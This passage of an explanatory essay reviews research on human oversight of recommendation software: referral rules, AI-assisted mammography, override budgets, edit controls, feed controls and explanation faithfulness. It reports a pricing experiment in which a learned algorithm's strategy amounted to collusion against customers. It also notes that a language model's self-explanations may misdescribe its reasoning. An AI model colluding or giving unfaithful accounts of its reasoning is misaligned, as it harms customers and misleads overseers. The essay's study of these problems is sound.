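The participants had also seen only 50 example cases before they started, and people may learn with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking. In either case, a hospital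 that set its referral threshold in the first month would need to measure *d* and *f* again.

### Trying out the split

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested selective automation on a task with lower stakes. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw an estimate of the chance that it was true, which the researchers had produced by calibrating the output of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. When the estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

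The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

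A second experiment, with new participants, tested every arrangement in the table except full automation, along with a simplified display. All the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. As in radiology, people improved accuracy on the cases where the AI was unsure, and showing them its estimate on those cases made almost no difference. Showing the estimate helps much more if the public insists that a person make every decision, raising predicted accuracy from 67.3% to 73.5%.

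Selective automation beat full automation by less than two points, and this advantage shrinks as the software improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still refer a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. However, the participants were ordinary members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might improve accuracy more.

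### One reader or two

Software can also set how much human attention a case gets while people still make every decision. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

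The second reading is the review in the referral rule, and the trial dropped it for the cases where it was least likely to find anything. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose by 29%.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not alone show that a programme works better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

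| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading saved a great deal of work without missing appreciably more cancers, but it does not show that it missed fewer interval cancers.

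It also can't show how much of the extra detection came from choosing the number of readers and how much came from the help with reading, since the AI group had both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that separated the two. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and any examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it.

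Radiologists who saw AI output did well in MASAI, which tempers the findings of the radiology experiment. But MASAI had no group in which software cleared women without a radiologist, so it does not directly support fully automating the low-risk cases.

### Rationing overrides

The referral rule applies the same penalty to every review. But in many public services, the number of beds or a supervisor's patience limits overrides, so using one today leaves one fewer for tomorrow. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this tradeoff for caseworkers who place homeless households.

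In each period two households arrive and there is one place. The default gives it to the needier household, but the other household might benefit more. The caseworker can then override the default, though only a fixed number of times. With τ periods and *k* overrides left, she should use one if the gain is at least

*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

where *V* is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods. The difference is the value of keeping the override for later.

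Suppose a decision-maker can override the machine once in two weeks. Each week, there is a 50% chance that overriding would gain nothing; otherwise, it would gain 10 points on average. Saving the override for the second week is therefore worth 5 points on average, so she should use it in the first week only if it would gain at least 5.

How often she uses the override in the first week depends on how the gains vary. If they are 2, 10 or 18 with equal probability, she uses it then a third of the time. If 90% of the gains are 2 and 10% are 82, the average is still 10, but she uses it in the first week only 5% of the time, because she does better to wait for one of the few large gains. Multiplying every gain by 100 changes neither figure. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, more generally, the best rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

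Under a fixed quota, a decision-maker who still has an override in the last week should use it for any gain, however small, because she has no later cases to save it for.

The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. No algorithm was in use then, so they trained a simple decision tree on the caseworkers' placements and counted departures from its predictions as overrides. When more households had recently left transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive service, caseworkers were less likely to override the tree by sending a household to an emergency shelter. This is consistent with the model, but also with any other explanation in which caseworkers respond to vacancies.

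Caseworkers also overrode more often on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday. Pokharel and colleagues link this to gains that vary little, which make waiting less valuable. That explanation seems doubtful, because such gains produce a nearly constant rate of overriding in their own 20-period simulation. Weekend staffing is at least as plausible, as they acknowledge, since difficult cases may wait until Monday.

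They expect more patience where a rare override can prevent a disaster, as in intensive care, but have not tested this. If they are right, a long run of accepted recommendations would not show that hospital staff had stopped exercising judgement, or that the hospital could safely remove their right to override.

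## Controls for approving, changing and steering the output

A manager with the right to override a recommendation might only be able to refuse the yoghurt order, or she might be able to change the forecast behind it. The table lists six controls, roughly in order of how much power they give her.

| Control | What the manager enters | What the software recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Yes or no | Nothing, or a new proposal after a no |
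| Choose from a short list | One of three order sizes | Nothing, since it has already worked out all three |
| Edit within limits | A number within one case of the proposal | The cost and the expected stock |
| Edit freely | Any number | The cost and the expected stock |
| Set goals, weights or limits beforehand | A forecast, a reserve or a spending cap | This order and all later ones |
| Undo afterwards | A cancellation | The stock records and the next proposal |

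The order is only rough, because a power to undo is worth little once the supplier has delivered.

### Approving, rejecting and choosing from a list

Suppose the school next door will be closed, so the manager expects to sell 30 cups before she can restock, not 40. With the usual reserve of 10, she needs one case, which would raise her stock from 31 cups to 43. If she can only approve or reject the order, she must take the two cases the software proposed or none, and will have either 55 cups or 31. Her knowledge about the school then helps only if ordering nothing is better than ordering two cases.

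A rejection also gives the software little information about what to change. It could mean that the order was too large, that the delivery day was wrong or that the shop no longer sells yoghurt, so a second proposal may be no better than the first. The same problem arises when an AI agent asks permission before each action and the user can only answer yes or no.

A list of one to three cases would solve the manager's problem, but a list fails when it omits the best option or comes out empty. Jugovac and Jannach describe online product finders where a shopper enters requirements for a camera, such as a maximum price, and sees only the cameras that meet all of them. A detailed form can easily rule out every camera. The software can then propose requirements to relax, though one study in their survey suggests that this suits experts and may make more work for novices.

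### Editing within limits

The best-known evidence on limited editing comes from three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (journal version 2018). In the first, 288 participants in a university laboratory predicted the percentiles that 20 real high-school students had reached on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could also use a statistical model built from thousands of students' records. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their average error was within five percentiles, and $1 less for each additional five percentiles of error.

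Before starting, most participants had to choose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. The researchers varied what changes participants could make to the model's forecasts if they chose the model. A second experiment repeated the task with tighter limits on those changes. It involved 816 people online, who could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents.

| Experiment | What participants could change | Share who chose the model |
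|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 32% |
| 1 | Up to 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| 1 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 2 | Nothing | 47% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Participants seem to have wanted some say over the result without much minding how much. A limit of two percentiles had almost the same effect as a limit of ten, although moving a forecast by two percentiles can reduce its error by at most two, and the bonus in the second experiment changed only with every five. It is sensible to prefer a model that you can change, since you can always leave its forecasts alone, but this doesn't explain why the size of the limit mattered so little. Participants also didn't use all the freedom they had. Those who could move forecasts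 by 10, 5 or 2 percentiles moved them on average by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 respectively.

In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use forecasts from an earlier participant, who was not an expert, if they could modify them. Being able to adjust imperfect advice may therefore make it more acceptable, whether or not it comes from an algorithm.

People usually turn away from a model after seeing it make mistakes, but participants in the first two experiments chose before they had seen any. The third experiment therefore had two rounds. The researchers assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts using the model unchanged, adjusting its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting them freely. They then told participants how well they had done and let them choose a method for ten more. People who had been allowed to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more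 likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. Limited adjustment satisfied people about as well as unlimited adjustment and led to better forecasts in the second round.

### The replication with bicycles

Participants in these experiments forecast students' test scores, an unusual task, and knew nothing about how the model worked. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) changed both in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people online to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Participants knew that the model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average.

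Of the 280 participants, 180 had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. 73.9% chose the model when they could change each of its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, compared with 51.1% when they could not change them at all. The other 100 did not have to choose, because they saw every forecast and could change it as they liked.

About half of the participants also saw graphs showing how each input, such as temperature, raised or lowered the predicted number of rentals. Among the 180, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

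This is decent evidence that the right to adjust matters more than a general account of how the model works, but weaker evidence that such an account has no effect. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have a choice, and the researchers didn't measure how closely anyone studied the graphs. People who saw them made slightly smaller errors on average, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small difference.

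### What the adjustments did to accuracy

In the test-score and bicycle experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts ended up more accurate than people who had to use them unchanged or not at all, although the changes did not improve the forecasts on average.

| Bicycle experiment | Average error |
|---|---|
| Participants who could not change the model's forecasts | 128.3 |
| Participants who could change them by up to 50 | 109.5 |
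| Participants who could change them freely | 100.0 |
| The model alone | About 80 |

Participants who could not adjust the model's forecasts did worst because about half of them rejected the model and relied on their own, much poorer forecasts. More participants used the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and this improved accuracy more than their adjustments reduced it.

We can work out how much harm it can outweigh. Let *S* be the average error of people's own forecasts and *M* the model's. Let *a*₀ be the share of people who use the model when they can't change it, *a*₁ the share when they can, and *x* the amount by which their changes increase the model's error.

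Average error without the right to adjust: *a*₀*M* + (1 − *a*₀)*S*

Average error with it: *a*₁(*M* + *x*) + (1 − *a*₁)*S*

Adjustment therefore pays when

*x* < (1 − *a*₀ ÷ *a*₁)(*S* − *M*)

The model's error was 17.5 percentiles, and we can assume that people's own forecasts are off by 25. In the first test-score experiment, 32% of people chose the model when they couldn't adjust it and 76% when they could. At those rates, the right to adjust would reduce overall error unless people's changes added more than 4.3 percentiles to the model's error. With changes limited to two percentiles, the shares were 47% and 68%, which lowers the threshold to 2.3. Changes within that limit can add at most two percentiles of error, so on these figures the tighter limit can't do net harm.

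This benefit disappears if people would use the model anyway. In that case, *a*₀ equals *a*₁ and the right side of the formula is zero, so allowing adjustments helps only if the changes themselves improve the forecasts. This applies to a supermarket that requires its managers to start from the software's order, and to a firm that could let the software act on its own. In the bicycle experiment, imposing the model would have beaten every arrangement that gave participants a say.

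Of the 280 participants, 68 had a lower error than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its forecasts. Each participant made only 20 predictions, so a fair number of the 68 may have been lucky.

### Editing freely

People who could edit the forecasts freely did better in these experiments than one might expect. In the first test-score experiment, a fourth group saw each of the model's forecasts and could enter any number. They moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with about five among people who had chosen to use the model with a limit on their changes. Yet nobody in the fourth group had an average error above 28 percentiles. In the bicycle experiment, the free editors had the lowest average error of the three groups, though not significantly lower than those with a limit, and their errors varied only about half as much.

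The likely reason is that everyone who could change the model's forecast freely saw it before entering a number. When changes were limited, people who rejected the model worked without it, and some of them made large errors. Showing people the forecast first may therefore improve accuracy more than limiting how far they can change it.

A cap on the size of edits can also block useful ones. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) reviews research on how managers adjust sales forecasts. At one British pharmaceutical company, large downward adjustments made forecasts better, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them worse on average. A tight limit would have permitted most of the harmful changes and blocked the useful ones. A limit did little harm to the test-score participants because they had no facts that the model lacked. But a manager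 who learns that a supplier has run out of stock needs to change the forecast by much more than two percent.

Stricter designs can also backfire. Feddersen cites an experiment in which overly restrictive software led people to make larger and more harmful adjustments. In another, when people had to explicitly request an adjustment or give a reason for it, they made fewer harmful changes and as many useful ones. When people have information the software lacks, requiring a request or a reason seems better than capping their adjustments.

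### Keeping control of prices

Free editing causes a different problem when a recommendation is one step in a longer plan. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied this with 300 participants in two German laboratories. Pairs of participants played rival firms selling the same product. In each round, both set a price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if it charged 4 or less. If the prices were equal, the firms shared the customers. Everyone played five games, and after each round there was a 95% chance of another round.

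A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could hand over all their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but could not take it back until the game ended. The rest could adopt the same algorithm as an adviser and override any price it recommended.

The algorithm had learned its strategy beforehand by playing against other algorithms:

1. It starts at 4, the price that earns the two firms the most between them.
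2. It stays at 4 as long as both firms charged 4 in the previous round.
3. If either firm charged anything else, it drops to 1.
4. It stays at 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4.

Over the five games, participants adopted the algorithm about 53% of the time when they had to give up control and about 82% when they could override it. This agrees with the forecasting experiments, but the 29-point gap partly reflects prudence. Participants who could override the algorithm had nothing to lose by adopting it, and it gave them a hint about what a rival with the same algorithm would do. Adoption fell from game to game in both groups, and faster among those who had to give up control.

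Participants who adopted the algorithm often overrode its recommendations. When it recommended 4, they charged 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time. Refusing to drop to 1 held prices down, because the algorithm kept recommending 1 until both firms had charged it. One participant's refusal could therefore prolong the low recommendations for both. These phases would have lasted about one round if everyone had complied, but they lasted almost two on average and 21 in the worst case.

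| Arrangement | Average market price in the last game |
|---|---|
| No algorithm available | 3.1 |
| Algorithm available, full handover only | 2.7 |
| Algorithm available, with overrides | 2.2 |

Overriding the algorithm reduced the firms' earnings. When two firms both handed control to it, each earned 120 per round, compared with about 69 when both adopted it but kept the right to override it. The overrides were good for customers, however, because the algorithm's strategy amounted to collusion. Whether an override counts as a failure therefore depends on whose interests the recommendation serves.

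Handing control to the algorithm left a firm open to exploitation. In 44 of the 127 games between a person and the algorithm, the person charged 3 and took every customer, charged 1 in the next round so that the algorithm would cooperate again, and then repeated the cycle. The firm using the algorithm earned about 21 per round in these games, compared with 90 in the others, and its owner could not intervene. The strategy earned the person 180 and then 30, an average of 105 per round, while cooperating would have earned 120. Normann and colleagues conclude that many people would rather beat a rival than earn more. A participant who stopped handing over control after facing such rivals was reacting to her results, so we shouldn't attribute all of the decline in delegation to algorithm aversion.

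### Setting goals and weights beforehand

A person can also change the software's inputs and let it recompute the recommendation. This gives her more power than editing a single order, because one change affects every later order, but it is harder to get a specific result this way.

The manager who wants one case of yoghurt tonight might try lowering the reserve. If she cuts it from 10 cups to 5, the reorder point falls from 50 to 45. One case would bring the stock to only 43, so the software still proposes two, and she may conclude that the setting doesn't work. If she cuts the reserve to 3, the software proposes one case. But if she then forgets to restore the reserve, the shop will carry only three spare cups when the school reopens, so she should have changed the forecast for one day instead.

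Feddersen tested this kind of control online with 230 people who worked, or wanted to work, in management or sales. Each reviewed two-week sales forecasts for three food products from Walmart. The model added up a general level of sales, a yearly pattern, a weekly pattern and the effect of special events. For one Memorial Day, it started from a level of 72, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, giving about 70.

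One group of participants saw only the forecasts and could drag each day's value up or down. A second group also saw the parts that made up the forecast but could still edit only the daily values. A third group could redraw the parts, so one change to the Monday effect moved both Mondays in the forecast.

| Design | Forecasts changed | Average error (model = 1) | Spread of errors (standard deviation) | Satisfaction score |
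|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts hidden, daily values editable | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 5.13 |
| Parts visible, daily values editable | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.74 |
| Parts visible and editable | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 | 4.31 |

All three groups made the forecasts slightly worse on average, and the differences between their averages could be due to chance. People who could edit the parts changed fewer forecasts, but the results varied most when they did. Four of the five largest adjustments in the experiment came from participants in this group who had edited only the parts.

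Having more ways to change the forecast didn't make participants feel more in control, either. Those who could edit everything felt less able to use their own intuition than those who could only drag daily values and didn't know how the model worked. Many wrote that they wanted more time or explanation. Participants had no outside information, and they earned a bonus for improving a forecast but faced no penalty for making it worse, so these conditions are close to a worst case for such tools. Experienced managers with proper training might use them well.

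Consumer sites have offered similar settings. In 2015 Google News let readers set a slider for each category of news. Jugovac and Jannach point out that readers can't tell whether moving every slider to the top has the same effect as leaving them all in the middle. If the site multiplies each article's score by its slider value, raising every slider equally leaves the ranking unchanged. If the sliders set how many articles readers see, raising them all changes the page. Readers also have to move the sliders again whenever their interests change.

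Some evidence suggests that such controls help at least some people. In one study, users adjusted how popular or recent their recommended films should be until they were satisfied, and they liked the adjusted list better than the original. In another, which compared several ways of stating preferences, including weights, satisfaction and perceived control did not differ overall, but people who knew the subject well were more satisfied with their choices when they used the more complex system.

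### Undoing a decision

Letting a manager cancel orders afterwards takes less of her attention than having her approve each one. If 20 of 100 orders are wrong, she has to look at all 100 to approve them individually, but she needs to act on at most 20 if she can cancel them afterwards. When she cancels an order, the software removes its items from the expected stock and recalculates the next proposal.

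Undo works only if someone notices the mistake while she can still reverse it. An order that goes out at six and leaves the warehouse at seven gives her an hour. Cancelling also restores the software's records but doesn't reverse everything people did in the meantime. A colleague who expected the yoghurt may have cleared a shelf for it, and a defendant released after a week has still spent that week in jail. Undo can reasonably replace approval in a shop with quick feedback and cheap returns, but it is a poor substitute where the first sign of an error is the harm it causes.

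### Steering a feed

Most people encounter these controls when they try to change what a website shows them. They rarely want to set weights, so designers have looked for ways to let them react to what is on the screen instead.

Users can steer some recommendation software by critiquing what it shows them. The software shows a restaurant, the user asks for a similar but cheaper one, and the software searches again. She doesn't have to know beforehand what she wants to spend, but she may need many rounds to find a suitable restaurant, and she may run out of options. Some systems combine critiques, so that one button asks for somewhere both cheaper and closer. Jugovac and Jannach compare two user studies of combined critiques. One found that they gave more accurate results in fewer steps, and the other found lower accuracy and more effort.

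A "not interested" button is easy to press, but the response is hard to interpret. Someone who rejects a pair of shoes may dislike that pair, already own it or not want to buy shoes at all. To address this, one experimental shopping system showed the user the assumption behind a recommendation, that she currently liked shoes, and let her mark it as wrong.

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers to test whether YouTube's feedback buttons change its recommendations. The buttons had a limited effect. According to Engadget, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button prevented 12%, and "not interested" prevented 11%.

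The channel button probably did best because it specifies exactly what to leave out, while a dislike doesn't. More than half of the unwanted recommendations still got through with the channel button. Mozilla surveyed 2,757 participants and found that people felt the controls didn't change their recommendations at all. The controls did have some effect, but a viewer who presses "not interested" and still gets about nine in ten of the unwanted videos has little reason to think so.

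Giving people a control that has no effect may be worse than giving them none. Jugovac and Jannach describe a 2012 experiment in which users whose feedback the system ignored were less satisfied than users who had no means of giving feedback. People do seem to accept very limited control as long as their input has an effect. In the test-score experiments, a nearly worthless right to adjust won participants over, and they saw every change they made take effect, however small it was.

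These findings are weak evidence of how many people use feed controls. Jugovac and Jannach note that a substantial fraction of users often won't rate items at all, and Mozilla's volunteers probably cared more about recommendations than most viewers do, since they had signed up for a study of ones they regretted.

The YouTube figures also predate the topic controls that large platforms added in 2025 and 2026. These let a person name a subject she wants to see less of, so the system no longer has to infer what she disliked. But the platform's designers still decide how much weight to give her request relative to what she watches afterwards, for example if she asks for less football and then watches every match that appears.

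## Giving the reasons for a recommendation

The viewer who keeps getting football could correct her feed more easily if she knew why each match appeared. The site may be recommending football because she watched it one evening, or because people with similar habits watch it, and each calls for a different correction. An explanation is a statement of why the system made a particular recommendation. Doctors and shop managers also hope that a bad reason will help them recognize a bad recommendation.

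### How software produces a reason

Consumer sites have long explained recommendations by pointing to similar people. The software finds the users whose ratings agree most with a viewer's (her "neighbours") and predicts that she will like what they liked. It can explain why it recommended a film by showing her how the neighbours rated it. Software can also compare items. It finds products that the same customers tend to buy, and explains a new suggestion by naming the earlier purchase that led to it.

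Other explanations match an item's attributes to what the person wants. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes) gives the example of a shop that recommends a phone because the customer said she preferred light models. Software can also learn such preferences. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) examines a feed of computer-science papers that gives each of 15,000 terms a weight, based on how strongly the term predicts that a researcher will want a paper. To explain a recommendation, the software scores each term by multiplying its weight by a value that measures how characteristic the term is of that paper. It then shows two to four high-scoring terms. A term with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.5 scores 0.4, while a term with a weight of 0.9 but a value of only 0.1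 scores 0.09.

Those products are the inputs' contributions, or how much each one moved the result up or down. A neural network has no such products, so other software has to estimate the contributions. One common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the network's results for inputs close to the original. Another method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order. Mozolewski, Zych and colleagues, in *Explainable Next-Purchase Recommendations*, chose SHAP for a film recommender partly because its contributions always add up to the prediction.

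A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the recommendation. The software finds it by varying the inputs and rerunning the model until the recommendation changes. In the yoghurt example, the store had 31 cups and the software proposed two cases. The explanation could be "with seven more cups in stock, the order would have been one case", because one case added to 38 cups would have been enough to reach the reorder point of 50. The smallest change is harder to define when the inputs have different units, because someone has to decide whether seven cups is a bigger change than three degrees of temperature.

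Finally, a language model can write the explanation. It may turn a list of contributions into a readable paragraph, or make the recommendation itself and then explain it.

Explanations are easier to promise than to produce. Nunes and Jannach excluded 57 papers from their review because the papers only mentioned explanations and did not describe them in detail.

### An order of 120 units

Say that a shop's software recommends an order of 120 bottles of lemonade and gives this explanation.

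| Part of the calculation | Bottles |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 |
| Promotion | +30 |
| Warm weather | +20 |
| Stock in hand | −10 |
| Recommended order | 120 |

The manager can check parts of the table against what she knows. If the shelf holds 40 bottles, not 10, the software should have subtracted 40, and the order should be 90. She can also see that the table has no line for the school next door, although the baseline may already include its pupils.

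If the promotion is off, subtracting 30 and ordering 90 is right if the software simply adds the four parts together, but many models don't work that way. Suppose a promotion alone sells 20 extra bottles and warm weather alone sells 10, but together they sell 50, because passers-by are more likely to notice the offer when they are thirsty. Then 20 of the 50 bottles can't be credited to either cause alone.

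SHAP divides them as follows:

1. If it adds the promotion first, the promotion accounts for 20 bottles. If it adds the promotion after the weather, the promotion accounts for 40. The average is 30.
2. If it adds the weather first, the weather accounts for 10 bottles. If it adds the weather after the promotion, the weather accounts for 30. The average is 20.

The manager therefore sees the same table. But if she cancels the promotion in this version of the software, the order falls to 80 (80 + 10 − 10), not 90. The contributions are a fair division of the 120 bottles in both versions, but she still can't learn from them what the software would recommend in other circumstances. A counterfactual explanation would show her this, because the software has to rerun the calculation to produce it.

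### Reasons that only sound plausible

Early expert systems could record which rules they had applied and show them to the user. Modern recommenders often rely on large sets of numbers with no obvious meaning, so designers sometimes produce the reason separately. Jannach and colleagues describe how a shop can search its sales records for patterns such as "customers who bought this also bought that", then attach one to an item that the software selected by another method. The reason shown to the user may then be true without explaining why the item was recommended.

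An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the recommendation. One rough test is to change the stated reason and run the software again. If the shop's software lists the promotion as the main reason but still recommends 120 bottles after the promotion is removed, the explanation is probably not faithful. An unfaithful explanation can mislead people who act on it, such as a customer who deletes an old purchase to get rid of a suggestion and finds that the suggestion stays.

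Many explanations are only partly faithful, sometimes by design. In a feed of recommended computer-science papers, the strongest terms are often the same from one paper to the next, so always showing them would give researchers few terms to correct. The feed's designers therefore added some randomness to the choice of terms, which made the explanations more varied but less accurate. Participants in Radensky's first experiment seemed to want less variety when they could also see a list of the terms that mattered most for the whole feed, though this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

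In Mozolewski's film recommender, the loss of accuracy comes from translating the model's hidden factors into genres. The model describes each film with 19 factors, and the researchers matched each factor to one of 19 genres so that people could understand it. Each factor correlated with several genres, but the matching procedure allowed it only one. A viewer told that the software recommended a film because she likes comedy may be seeing the effect of a factor that also correlates with musicals.

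Another risk is that a language model writing the explanation may add reasons the software did not use. Given the lemonade table, it might write, accurately, that the promotion and the warm weekend will raise demand. It might also add that customers stock up before the holidays, which the ordering software could not have considered because it has no calendar. If the language model made the recommendation itself, its explanation is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the recommendation.

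### What explanations are for

Jannach and colleagues list nine purposes for explaining recommendations. The four that matter most here are transparency (showing how the system works), better decisions, trust, and persuading people to try or buy something. The others are satisfaction, education, speed, finding faults in the software, and letting users tell the system that it is wrong. Only seven of more than 200 papers focused on letting users correct the system.

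In 2000 one of the first studies, by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, tested how persuasive film viewers found different ways of showing how their "neighbours", viewers with similar tastes, had rated a film. A simple bar chart was particularly persuasive. In Jannach's version of the chart, three neighbours gave the film one or two stars, seven gave it three, and 23 gave it four or five. A system that recommends whatever the neighbours liked will produce a favourable chart for almost every film it suggests, so the chart is weaker evidence than it looks. It can make a viewer keener on all the suggested films without helping her to pick out the ones she would dislike.

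In 2005 Bilgic and Mooney asked whether explanations of book recommendations helped readers predict their own opinion of a book, which is a better test of whether an explanation serves the reader. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, think that the readers and the system together probably did better than either would have alone, but point out that Bilgic and Mooney never compared the explanations with something simpler, such as the book's title or the system's predicted rating.

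Gedikli and colleagues later ran a similar test on ten kinds of explanation with 105 people. Participants rated recommended films after seeing only the explanation. They then saw all the details and a trailer for each film and rated it again, in a different order and without being told that the films were the same. If the two ratings agreed, the explanation had helped participants judge the film, whereas a higher first rating meant that it had led them to overrate the film.

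Clouds of descriptive words, such as "witty" or "treasure", produced almost no gap between the rating viewers expected to give a film and the rating they gave after watching it. Viewers overestimated films most when the explanation simply said how many other users had given the film four stars or more. On this measure, an explanation that persuades people by raising their expectations above their eventual opinion is worse at helping them decide, but a shop that earns money from each sale has a reason to use it. Participants also took significantly longer to use the word clouds.

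An explanation that raises trust in every recommendation equally, whether right or wrong, can make decisions worse. The manager who adopted 88 of her 100 recommendations made 84 right decisions. If explanations led her to accept three more right recommendations and four more wrong ones, her adherence would rise to 95%, but she would make only 83 right decisions. The vendor could still accurately report that explanations had increased trust in the product.

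### Real reasons and random ones

If people use explanations to understand a system, random explanations should help them much less than real ones. *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) tested this with ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten people who hire for companies. Each participant read a CV or a vacancy and chose the best match from five recommendations.

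The recommendations came from a neural network with attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate how important each fact was to the result. The researchers displayed the weights as a graph and a bar chart, and used ChatGPT to turn them into text. Each participant did the task twice with the same five recommendations, once with the real weights and once with randomised weights.

| Average result | Random explanations | Real explanations |
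|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Helped me to understand the recommendation (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Helped me to decide (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |
| Time to decide | 366 seconds | 330 seconds |

No difference was statistically significant in any of the three groups, and only seven of the 30 participants changed their choice between rounds. Many seem to have read their own reasons into the explanations. Recruiters and company representatives most often chose a candidate whose work experience resembled the vacancy. The random explanation gave this experience below-average importance, but participants still described it as the model's main argument.

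In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, a summary of his work, Schellingerhout (2024) concludes that trying to persuade such users that the model is right is futile, because they will apply their own expertise anyway. He prefers to give them arguments they can use in their own reasoning, each tied to something in the CV or vacancy.

This is a reasonable design proposal, but the experiment was a lenient test of random explanations. The random explanations still used real facts about the candidates, and only the importance given to each fact was wrong. In the text explanations, which most participants preferred, the difference could be as small as "somewhat important" instead of "very important". Participants had also usually made up their minds before the second round. Even the real weights were hard to interpret because they had no minus sign, so a fact that counted heavily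 against a candidate could have a weight of 0.9. The lower correctness with real explanations means little, because the "right" answer was whichever match had gone furthest on a Chinese recruitment site.

People rated random explanations about seven out of ten for helping them understand how the model reached its recommendation, so a firm can't use such ratings to tell whether its explanations are any good.

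*Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Inel, 2024) surveyed 124 papers that tested explanations of recommendations on users, and found that the results mostly come from particular groups that may not represent the people who use such systems. An explanation that suits one of those groups may not suit a 60-year-old looking for work.

### Explanations when the software is wrong

An explanation that teaches people nothing can still improve their decisions if it makes them more likely to follow software that is more accurate than they are. Many experiments appear to show that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal and colleagues looked at eight of them and found that in every one the software would have done better alone. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time by themselves and 75% of the time with software that explained its answers. The software alone was right 87% of the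 time, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their score.

To remove this advantage, the researchers chose tasks and examples on which people and software were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The software was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants could earn more by beating the software.

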